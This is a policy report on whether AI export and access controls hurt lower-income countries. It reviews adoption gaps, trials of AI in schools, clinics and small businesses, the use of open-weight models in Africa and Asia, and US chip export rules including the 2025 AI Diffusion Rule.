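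Organisations also have difficulty adopting AI. Kapur and Rosenberg studied this in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the American think tank New America, using interviews, surveys and case studies of AI projects in the Global South. They argue that the gap between what AI can do and what it is doing matters more than frontier capabilities. They point to scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, and look at how AI could fit better into existing workflows. This is the slow adoption stage that the UN's scientific panel described. A health ministry that keeps its records on paper has to digitise them before a model can search them, and somebody has to maintain the system after the pilot's funding ends.

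Governments could pay to remove some of these obstacles, but many are short of money. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), Grigorian writes that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies badly. He thinks countries can still gain a lot from adopting AI if they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use it.

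A rough calculation supports him. A country of 20 million people with an income per person of $1,175, the top of the World Bank's low-income group, has a national income of $23.5 billion. If the government collects 15% of that, its annual budget is about $3.5 billion. A single $500 million training run would use about 14% of the budget, and the resulting model would be well behind the frontier within a year. That is enough to explain why such a country doesn't build one, even without international controls.

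### The price of a subscription

Most AI companies offer a free version, usually with limits on use or a weaker model. A standard paid plan from a leading American company costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year.

The plan costs less than 0.3% of an average income in the United States, where national income per person is more than $80,000 a year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a low-income country, so its income per person is at most $1,175 a year and the same plan costs at least 20% of it. The UN's Broadband Commission treats basic internet service as affordable if it costs less than 2% of monthly income per person. To take the same share of income as in the United States, the plan would have to cost a Congolese user about 30 cents a month or less.

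In Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, the plan would take between 5% and 20% of income. A programmer in Nairobi who earns several times the average might well find it worthwhile, and an employer might pay for it, but a primary school teacher would find it hard to justify.

National income per person also overstates what most people can spend. It includes company profits and government revenue as well as wages, and in a country with high inequality most people earn less than the average. But companies can charge less in poorer markets, and an organisation can spread the cost of one system over many people. If a local firm used an API to answer farmers' questions for one cent each, a farmer could ask one every week for 52 cents a year. Free and shared services like this are more likely than the $20 subscription to lead to mass use in poor countries, though the people who depend on them will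 often get an older or smaller model.

### How much of the gap could controls explain?

Controls can explain very little of the present gap in use. The gap was already 12.1 points in March 2026, three months before the American order that barred non-US persons from using two Anthropic models. Until then, most lower-income countries could buy access to the leading assistants on much the same terms as rich ones. The exceptions were countries under American sanctions and countries that companies chose not to serve. Iran is under heavy sanctions, yet Microsoft estimates that its share of AI users rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Coverage there is thin, so the estimate is unreliable, but sanctions don't appear to have cut Iran off from AI.

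Microsoft's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap in AI use between North and South is due to causes other than missing electricity, connections and skills. In the first quarter of 2026, AI users were equal to 39% of the people with basic digital skills in the North (27.5 out of 70.1) and 32% in the South (15.4 out of 48.2). If people with digital skills in the South had used AI at the northern rate, the South's share of users would have been 18.9%, and the gap would have been 8.6 points instead of 12.1. The other causes therefore account for 3.5 points, or 29% of the gap. The estimate is 42% if the calculation instead starts by raising the South's skills to the northern level.

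This range is only a rough guide, because the figures for AI use cover people aged 15 to 64 while those for electricity and internet cover everyone, and some people without measured digital skills must be using AI anyway. Controls could account for only part of that 29% to 42%, since prices, languages, shared phones and the kinds of jobs people do also contribute to it.

Rates of AI use differ almost as much between some countries with similar access to the models as they do between the Global North and South. South Africa and Thailand are both upper-middle-income countries with access to the main assistants, but their rates were 10.7 percentage points apart in the first quarter of 2026. Among rich countries, the United States had a rate of 31.3%, well below Spain's 44.2%, even though it is home to the leading AI companies.

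The gap in building AI is harder to judge. Chip restrictions could have slowed a country like India, which has engineers and money, but the poorest countries could not have afforded frontier training even without them. A chip shortage may also raise the price of running models locally.

The strong version of premise 1 is poorly supported. The gap in users is widening in percentage points and roughly constant as a ratio, and the history of technology gives little reason to expect it to close by itself. Some countries, such as Laos and Vietnam, are doing better. For most of the others, critics of controls would have to rely on the weaker version of the premise, that a control would make a persistent gap worse.

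Access restrictions could limit AI use in lower-income countries in future even if they haven't yet. As more people get electricity, phones and skills, fewer will have another reason not to use AI, so a restriction will affect a larger share of the population. Speakers of languages that current models handle poorly could be affected soonest. If the next generation of models is the first to work well in Lao or Chichewa, and an access order keeps it out of Laos and Malawi, people there will have to wait until an open-weight model is as good in their language. Open models are only months behind on general tests, but those tests contain very little Lao or Chichewa, so they don't show how long that wait would be.

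## What lower-income countries gain from AI, and whether they need the most advanced models

Critics of controls must also establish premise 2, that what a control withholds matters for development. A country's loss is the difference in benefit between the best model and the best one it can still get. Suppose an order cuts schools off from a new model that would raise test scores by 10 points, but they can still download one that raises scores by 8. Pupils then score 2 points lower than they would have with the new model. Randomised trials, in which researchers draw lots to decide who gets an AI tool, usually compare AI with no AI, so they would measure the 8-point or 10-point gain but not the 2-point difference. They are still the best evidence of what AI does for people in poorer countries.

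### Tutoring

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme that World Bank researchers ran at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible first-year senior secondary students volunteered, and the researchers offered places by lottery for twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. Power cuts and internet failures were common.

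After six weeks, these students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations on English alone, and 0.21 on the schools' regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

The World Bank team equates the result with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That conversion seems to come from an estimate that a school year in poorer countries raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, according to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Dividing 0.31 by those figures gives about 1.5 to 2 years, but the 0.31 includes scores on questions about AI and digital skills. The English effect alone gives 1.1 to 1.5 years. The students who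 lost the draw had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English.

In a later trial in Sierra Leone, AI sessions replaced ordinary maths lessons, so pupils had no extra hours of teaching. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and their pupils gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams.

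Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The estimates imply an effect of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among stronger and better-off students in Nigeria. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back, and they do not expect more capable models alone to solve this.

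Older technology has also produced gains. In Ghana, pupils used a maths tutor called Rori on WhatsApp in a trial that began in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. Their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points, compared with 2.12 for pupils without it, though a quarter of the 637 pupils dropped out of the study. But De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye in which a chatbot could set back students who relied on it too heavily, while prompts designed to protect learning gave better results.

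### Clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a full medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the officer fills in a patient's record, and shows a red warning if it detects a serious error.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

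A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports 14-day treatment failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The two groups saw different mixes of patients across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Penda already had high standards, which left less room for improvement than at a typical public clinic.

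The tool did improve notes and treatment plans. The model cost only $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. At 1,000 visits a day, the whole network would pay less than $15,000 a year for the model. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch a likely heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. One such case would barely change an average over thousands of patients, however much it matters to the family.

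Clinicians often ignored the tool's warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. A better model would probably have the same problem.

The results from Nigeria are more discouraging. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a large language model. A physician examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients found little or no improvement,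 and laboratory tests showed the same.

This casts some doubt on the fall in errors at Penda, which doctors also judged from records. AI may make notes look better without improving care much. In Kano, part of the problem was that health workers had missed symptoms, so the model wasn't given them. When the researchers gave it the physician's list of symptoms, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. A newer model might close more of it.

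### Business and farm advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months and gave a random group access to an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

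GPT-4 is now an old model, but owners of small firms still have to pick out the useful suggestions from what AI gives them. A model that gave fewer bad suggestions would help, as would one that knew more about the owner's business, although much of that is known only to the owner.

The evidence on farming is thinner, even though farming matters most to many of the poorest people. More than a million farmers use FarmerChat, an advice tool from the non-profit Digital Green, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Voice is especially important for users with little schooling. The number of users is weak evidence that the advice makes anyone less poor, but a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages, listed in the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, will measure yields and household income as well as knowledge.

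### What trials of old models can show

The models in these trials were soon out of date. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, calculates that AI trials last an average of 11.3 months from planned start to planned end, long enough for more than three generations of models. Agweyu and colleagues call their own result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

The good results therefore don't depend on access to today's most advanced models. Developers have since released open-weight models that are stronger than GPT-4, so if controls withheld only the newest models, a school in Benin City could still repeat the 2024 programme, probably with a better AI tutor.

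The trials do not rule out that newer models would help more. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group the best model and another a cheaper one. CGD recommends that trials add a third group of this kind, using a version of the tool that a government could afford to run at scale. In the Sierra Leone trial, all the AI classrooms switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro at the same time, so nobody can separate the two models' effects. The disappointing results are also provisional, because a null result for GPT-4o in 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

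Penda's decisions suggest that raw capability was not its main problem. It chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians needed a warning before they told the patient what to do next. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better on hard medical questions but took too long. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Before either version, Penda used simple reminders without AI, which, together with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

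### Using, adapting and building

Whether an older model is good enough also depends on what a country wants to do with it.

| Aim | Main requirements | Will a model some months old do? |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI services | A connection and an affordable app or API | Usually, if it works well in the local language |
| Run and adapt models | Downloadable weights, some chips, local data and engineers | Usually, as long as developers keep releasing better ones |
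| Train frontier models | Enormous compute, capital and a large research team | No, because the aim is to match the newest models |

Writing in The Straits Times, Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that for most users in the region, a model's value depends on its price, its performance in languages such as Khmer or Vietnamese, the risk that a foreign government will restrict it, and the cost of changing supplier. Each of these matters more than a slightly better score on an English-language benchmark. For example, a hospital that can choose between the world's best model in English and a decent one in Khmer should often choose the second.

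If Chan is right that price and language matter most, a rule that delays the newest model by a few months does little damage, but a supplier that can withdraw its service is a serious risk, even if the service uses an old model. A clinic that has built its records system around one company's API would lose a working tool overnight if that company cut off access. Penda reduced this risk by designing AI Consult so that it can switch to another model.

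Organisations that run and adapt a model for their own use usually need far less capability than the most advanced models offer. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, took Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, asked two Nigerian doctors to rate answers from both models. The adapted model scored 4.9% higher overall than the original. The gain is modest, the researchers were testing their own organisation's product, and the ratings don't measure whether any mother received better care. A newer base model might have done as well without the extra training.

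Few lower-income countries have a good reason to train frontier models, though an older model would not meet the needs of one that wanted to. Umar Saif, whose views appear in VoxDev's *Recent work by Oliver Hanney*, thinks that data and politics are the real bottlenecks to AI in developing countries and that the rush to build sovereign AI may be a costly distraction. Chan also doubts that South-East Asian governments should try to reproduce the whole supply chain. India has more reason than most to build its own AI, because it has many engineers and a domestic market that could repay some of the cost. Other governments can get much of the security they want by keeping copies of open weights and enough chips to run them.

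### Where being months behind matters

In some work, the value of a model depends on which models other people have. A bank that defends itself with an older model is worse off if its attackers have a newer one. But a pupil in Freetown learns just as much about fractions from Gemini even if pupils in London get a better tutor.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a need for the most advanced models. Open-weight models trail the best cyber models by six to seven months, and developers reserve some of their strongest ones for selected organisations. During that time, someone with a better model could find flaws that a bank in Dhaka cannot. The bank still gets some protection, because companies with access to the best models repair widely used software and send out the fixes. But they won't repair a tax system or mobile payment platform that local programmers wrote, so countries with a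 lot of such software have a strong claim to early access.

Exporters also compete with firms that use the best models. The essay *What can poor countries sell in the AI age?* argues that AI threatens both manufacturing and service exports from lower-income countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* adds that countries need "entry-level" industries where workers can gain skills before moving on to harder work. A software company in Bengaluru or Manila that can't use the best coding model will have trouble keeping clients whose other suppliers can. However, access will not help it keep clients who cancel contracts because they can now do the work themselves with AI.

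In research, whether lower-income countries need the most advanced models depends on the problem being studied. A vaccine that scientists in Boston discover with a frontier model can protect people in Malawi if Malawi can buy it. But scientists in rich countries have less reason to study a cassava disease or a local strain of malaria, so researchers in Africa who work on these problems may need the best models themselves.

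Björkegren (2026), in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, makes a broader case for advanced AI in poor countries. Basic models are mainly good at retrieving information, while frontier models can plan, use other software and finish complex tasks. Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income ones. A model that helps accountants work faster is of little use to a shopkeeper who doesn't have one, but a model that can do the accounts by itself might help a great deal.

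I think this is the best argument that the poorest countries need very capable models, though the trials barely test it, since they mostly covered chatbots and advice. But Björkegren also doubts that cheap intelligence would transform every part of a poor economy. Even millions of data scientists would not help smallholder farms much, because other things hold farming back. AI also needs records it can read, and many shops, clinics and schools don't keep them. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes an even more sceptical argument, that extra capability adds little value in most applications, with coding an exception.

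If a frontier model becomes able to keep a shop's accounts without an expert, an open-weight model may be able to do the same some months later. A short delay would leave the shopkeeper without such a tool for those months, while a rule that permanently kept available models below that level would mean the shopkeeper never got one. So for most lower-income countries, how long a control lasts matters more than having the newest model on the day it comes out.

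### What people build on open-weight models

Chinese companies supply many of the open-weight models that developers use. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a *New York Times* analysis of data from eight million users of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to more than 400 models. Chinese open models accounted for about half of the use, up from less than a quarter a year before. They also made up 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Both figures cover developers everywhere, so neither measures use in lower-income countries.

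Most of the evidence for Africa is about individual projects. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) describes JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses Chinese models alongside Western ones for high-volume tasks, such as extracting data from claims.

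Chinese state media have a reason to choose success stories, and no trial has tested Simons's comparison, but Western outlets describe some of the same projects. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report from Radio France Internationale, covers Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developers tried models from Meta and Google before choosing Alibaba's Qwen, which handled Ugandan languages better.

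The paper *Sunflower* (2025) reports the best translation accuracy of any system for 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. Its two models are small by current standards, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They still sometimes produce false content, and good translation doesn't guarantee good farm advice. But the paper offers a practical way to serve languages that large companies neglect, which is for people in each region to build small models for their own needs.

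Price is part of Kimi's attraction. In June 2026 an article on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, summarising *Foreign Policy*, put it at about $3.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5, both American models. The same article quotes the Kenyan AI researcher Shikoh Gitau, who wants Africa to aim for "minimum viable intelligence", small models that do one job well in farming, health or education. Gitau says that training a model in an African language can cost 3 to 30 times as much as in English, so a cheap starting point is especially valuable.

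Developers in South and South-East Asia also build on other people's open models. The Indian company Sarvam AI made Sarvam-M, released in 2025, by further training a model from the French developer Mistral for Indian languages. Later that year AI Singapore, a rich country's national programme that makes models for all of South-East Asia, released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Qwen. These examples show that developers with modest budgets can realistically adapt existing models, though not how many people use the results.

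Open weights give developers control over the model they have, but not over the next one. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* warns that African developers remain at the mercy of the companies that produce the models and the countries where those companies are based. For example, Alibaba could decide not to publish a better version of Qwen, though the Sunflower team would keep the one it has.

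### If open release ended

Some proposals for international controls would restrict the open release of strong models. Sunflower and JibuDocs would keep working after such a rule, because their developers already have the files, but users of open-weight models would fall further behind over time. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier in early December 2026. If no better one were released for two years and the frontier kept advancing, anyone who relied on open weights would be about 27 months behind.

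The effect would also depend on who stopped releasing open-weight models. If only Chinese companies did, developers could turn to the best American one, which in December was 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one. Many projects could tolerate that loss, though a model's general score doesn't show how well it handles Luganda or Khmer. If companies in every country stopped, developers would have to rely on old model files or on services that a foreign company or government could withdraw.

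If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, people who only use a chatbot might hardly notice at first. Businesses that process thousands of documents would probably pay more, because closed developers would face less competition. A health ministry that cannot legally send patient records abroad would have to keep using an ageing model unless a company agreed to install a newer one inside the country. Some companies let customers adapt closed models through an API, but they set the terms and can retire the underlying model. They also have little commercial reason to serve Kakwa, which only a few hundred thousand people speak in Uganda and neighbouring countries.

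A ban on releasing only the largest models would do less damage, since HelpMum and Sunflower both started from much smaller ones. But developers often improve small models by distilling large ones. If the large models became closed and their owners prevented distillation, small models would improve more slowly too.

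## Chip export controls and countries outside the US-China rivalry

Even the small open-weight models that teams in Uganda and Nigeria have adapted need chips to run. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips since 2022, longer than any government has restricted AI models, so chip controls are the best place to start testing premise 3, that controls fall harder on latecomers than on leaders.

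### Where the compute is

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (November 2026), which has the newest figures, identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre electrical capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. If companies carry out their published plans, the total will reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73% in the United States and 93% in the ten largest national markets, including the United States. All other countries together would have about 3.4 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the American total.

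The study puts China at only 2.5 gigawatts in 2030, or 5%, which is probably too low. The UN's scientific panel credited China with 15% of the computing power in the largest clusters in 2025, and Chinese companies may publish less about their plans. Announced data centres also don't always get built, in any country.

Countries other than the United States and China have had a small share of AI supercomputer performance for years. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 70% and China about 20% at the start of 2019, and 75% and 15% in March 2025. That left roughly 10% for all other countries at both dates, though the early data are patchy. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) covers a longer period, using the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The top 5% of countries held 58% of the listed capacity in 1993 and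 65% in 2023, and only 56 countries have a machine on the list. Most of this concentration came before any export control on AI chips, so the controls can't have caused it.

A country without chips can rent them. A cloud customer sends data and programs over the internet to someone else's data centre and pays by the hour. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location therefore doesn't determine who can use it. Suppose a company in Nairobi wants 64 advanced chips for a week to adapt a small model. At $3 per chip per hour, it would pay about $32,000. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost about $1.9 million, not including servers, cooling and electricity.

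Renting is far cheaper for occasional work, but the customer usually has to pay in dollars. Renting abroad also brings the same problems with data laws and cut-offs as using a foreign company's API.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

From October 2023 the United States required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and about forty other countries, including Pakistan, Egypt, Vietnam and the Gulf states. India, Indonesia and most of Africa and Latin America could still buy them without one. Just before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries.

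Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and Britain, could keep buying chips without limit. All eighteen are high-income. American officials would normally refuse licences for exports to Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia and Iran in this group, but also Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan. Every other country was in a middle group that ranged from Malawi and India to Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

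The Bureau capped the chips each country in the middle group could buy, measured by total processing performance. This is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Each country's quota up to the end of 2027 was 790 million units, or roughly 50,000 of the advanced chips of the time, at about 15,800 units each. Because the quota counted performance, a country that waited for chips twice as powerful could have bought only about 25,000 of them.

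According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its country's cap to 100,000 chips by agreeing to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

Small orders were exempt. A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 chips, without a licence and without using any of the country's quota. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary, arms-embargoed countries could not use this exemption.

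Companies could also escape the country cap by getting an authorisation of their own, if they met security and reporting requirements. There were two kinds:

- A universal authorisation was for companies based in the United States or an allied country. They could build in many countries, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25% outside the allied group in total. American companies also had to keep at least half of it at home.
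- A national authorisation was open to companies based in the middle group. It allowed one company to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

These authorisations could matter more than the cap. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million chips could have put 70,000 in India, more than the whole quota for Indian buyers without an authorisation.

The rule also covered model weights, which no American export control had done before. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in allied countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. A Nigerian bank could have kept using a covered model through an API, but would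 have needed a licence to run it on its own servers. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the motives behind the rule would outlast the Biden administration. The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models suggests that this was right.

### Where the limits would have mattered

The table gives rough estimates of how large these limits were. It assumes that a chip costs $30,000 and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

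| Limit | Chips | Cost of the chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 1,700 | $51 million | 2.4 megawatts |
| Country cap to the end of 2027 | 50,000 | $1.5 billion | 70 megawatts |
| Doubled country cap | 100,000 | $3 billion | 140 megawatts |
| One company with a national authorisation, over two years | 320,000 | $9.6 billion | 450 megawatts |

Public data are too incomplete to identify with certainty the largest cluster in a lower-income country other than China. In one of the better-known projects, Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres across Africa, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. This is above the yearly exemption but only 6% of the country cap, and Cassava could have stayed within the exemption by spreading the purchase over two calendar years.

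The cap would have mattered even less to most poor countries. The country of 20 million people in the earlier example had an annual government budget of about $3.5 billion. It would have to spend 43% of one year's budget to buy 50,000 chips, and it would also need facilities and electricity to run them.

The exemption alone would have allowed a good deal of everyday AI use. If each of 1,700 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second and ran half the time, they could serve about 15 million people who each used 5,000 tokens a day. That speed is plausible only for a small or medium-sized model, but several buyers in the same country could each have used the exemption.

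The cap also left room for a large training run. In three months, 50,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones a second, which is above the rule's threshold for an advanced model. But a country would have had to put nearly its whole quota into one cluster, leaving almost nothing for its hospitals, universities and businesses.

India could realistically have reached the cap. In 2025 the Indian government said its national AI programme had lined up about 38,000 chips from private providers, and that was only part of the country's demand. Some of these chips arrived before the rule and would not have counted towards the cap, but India would probably still have needed a doubled quota or company authorisations before the end of 2027.

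The pressure would have varied across South-East Asia. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists private AI infrastructure projects in Thailand and the Philippines, but the biggest data centres in the region's lower-income countries were being built in Malaysia. Foreign cloud companies backed many of them, so the 7% limit might have restricted Malaysia before its national quota did.

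The Gulf states, which are rich, had the largest plans. Two days after the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the campus would hold about 3.6 million chips, 71 times the country cap.

For the Congo and other arms-embargoed countries, the limits would have applied from the first chip. A university in Kinshasa that wanted a single server with eight advanced chips would have had to apply for a licence and would probably have been refused. Few buyers there could afford such a server, so the total loss would have been small, but a limit that low also hurts the small local projects that are most realistic in a poor country. The licence requirement of October 2023 already covered embargoed countries.

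### Criticisms and replies

Critics objected that the rule divided the world into two tiers. When the Commerce Department withdrew it, the department also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The rule grouped countries by security ties rather than income, so Poland and Switzerland would also have faced caps. But no lower-income country was among the eighteen allies, so every lower-income country would have faced a limit that Germany and Japan did not.

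The authorisations for companies could have added to this inequality. Strict security standards and reports on every site are fixed costs, which are hardest to bear for small companies, such as a cloud provider in Lagos or Dhaka with a single site. The 1,700-chip exemption protected such companies while they were small, but they would have faced the paperwork when they tried to grow. American companies would probably have owned more of the compute in poorer countries as a result. Local users might still have got a good service, perhaps sooner than from a local company, but with the kind of dependence that *The LLM Mirage* warned about.

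Critics also warned that countries unable to get enough American chips would turn to China. This was unlikely for most countries in 2025, because they were far below the cap and Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. The risk would have increased as Chinese production grew while the cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027. Customers also choose a supplier for years at a time, so fear of a future shortage alone might have put some of them off American chips.

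Getting a licence takes time as well as money. A company that has leased a building and hired engineers has to pay for both while it waits for permission, and its chips are becoming obsolete. A six-month delay matters a great deal if a model can fall behind the frontier in less than a year.

The main reply is that chips sold to third countries can end up in China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide, but even its lower end shows that controlling direct sales to China doesn't keep all the chips out. Controls on sales to third countries can reduce smuggling, and a cap on sales to each country limits how many chips can be smuggled through it.

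The rule didn't fit this purpose perfectly. Thirty front companies in different countries could have used the small-order exemption to buy 51,000 chips a year between them. A cap also doesn't track chips after they arrive, whereas inspections or location checks could do so without limiting how many chips honest buyers could purchase. Defenders of the rule could answer that such checks were hard to run in 150 countries in early 2025, and that a quota was at least easy to enforce.

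Defenders also pointed out that the caps exceeded demand in most countries. The arithmetic above supports this for nearly all of Africa and much of Latin America and Asia. But the countries most likely to reach the cap, such as India and Malaysia, were the ones with a realistic chance of catching up in building AI. For them, the rule would have worked like denial in the model earlier in this report.

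### What came after the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline. The administration planned a replacement but gave no timetable or outline. The licence requirements of October 2023 stayed in place, so the countries that gained most were those, like India, that had never needed a licence before the rule.

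The department issued three pieces of guidance on the same day, covering the use of chips to train AI models, signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The last matters for lower-income countries that see Huawei as an alternative. The department argued that Huawei had probably made its best chips with American technology in breach of export controls, so a company that used them could also break American law.

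The US then put more effort into selling AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program to promote complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on the program that October (Federal Register, 2025). Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reports that Trump signed trade agreements the same month with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam that aimed to secure minerals for AI infrastructure. Cambodia had been in the diffusion rule's most restricted group nine months earlier.

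A country that wants chips is clearly better off with an exporter looking for customers than with a cap, but the United States still aims to keep its lead. In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of this policy, said the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". He also accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". A ministry that buys its chips, cloud service and models in one American package may worry that Washington could do the same, particularly after June 2026.

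### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Helberg's remarks introduced Pax Silica, an American-led group that formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, predicts that growth will flow "through and across all levels" of that chain. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Bean also notes that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

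*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists India, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and Argentina among the consortium's members as of June 2026, but no African country. The Congo and its cobalt are therefore outside a group that exists partly to secure minerals.

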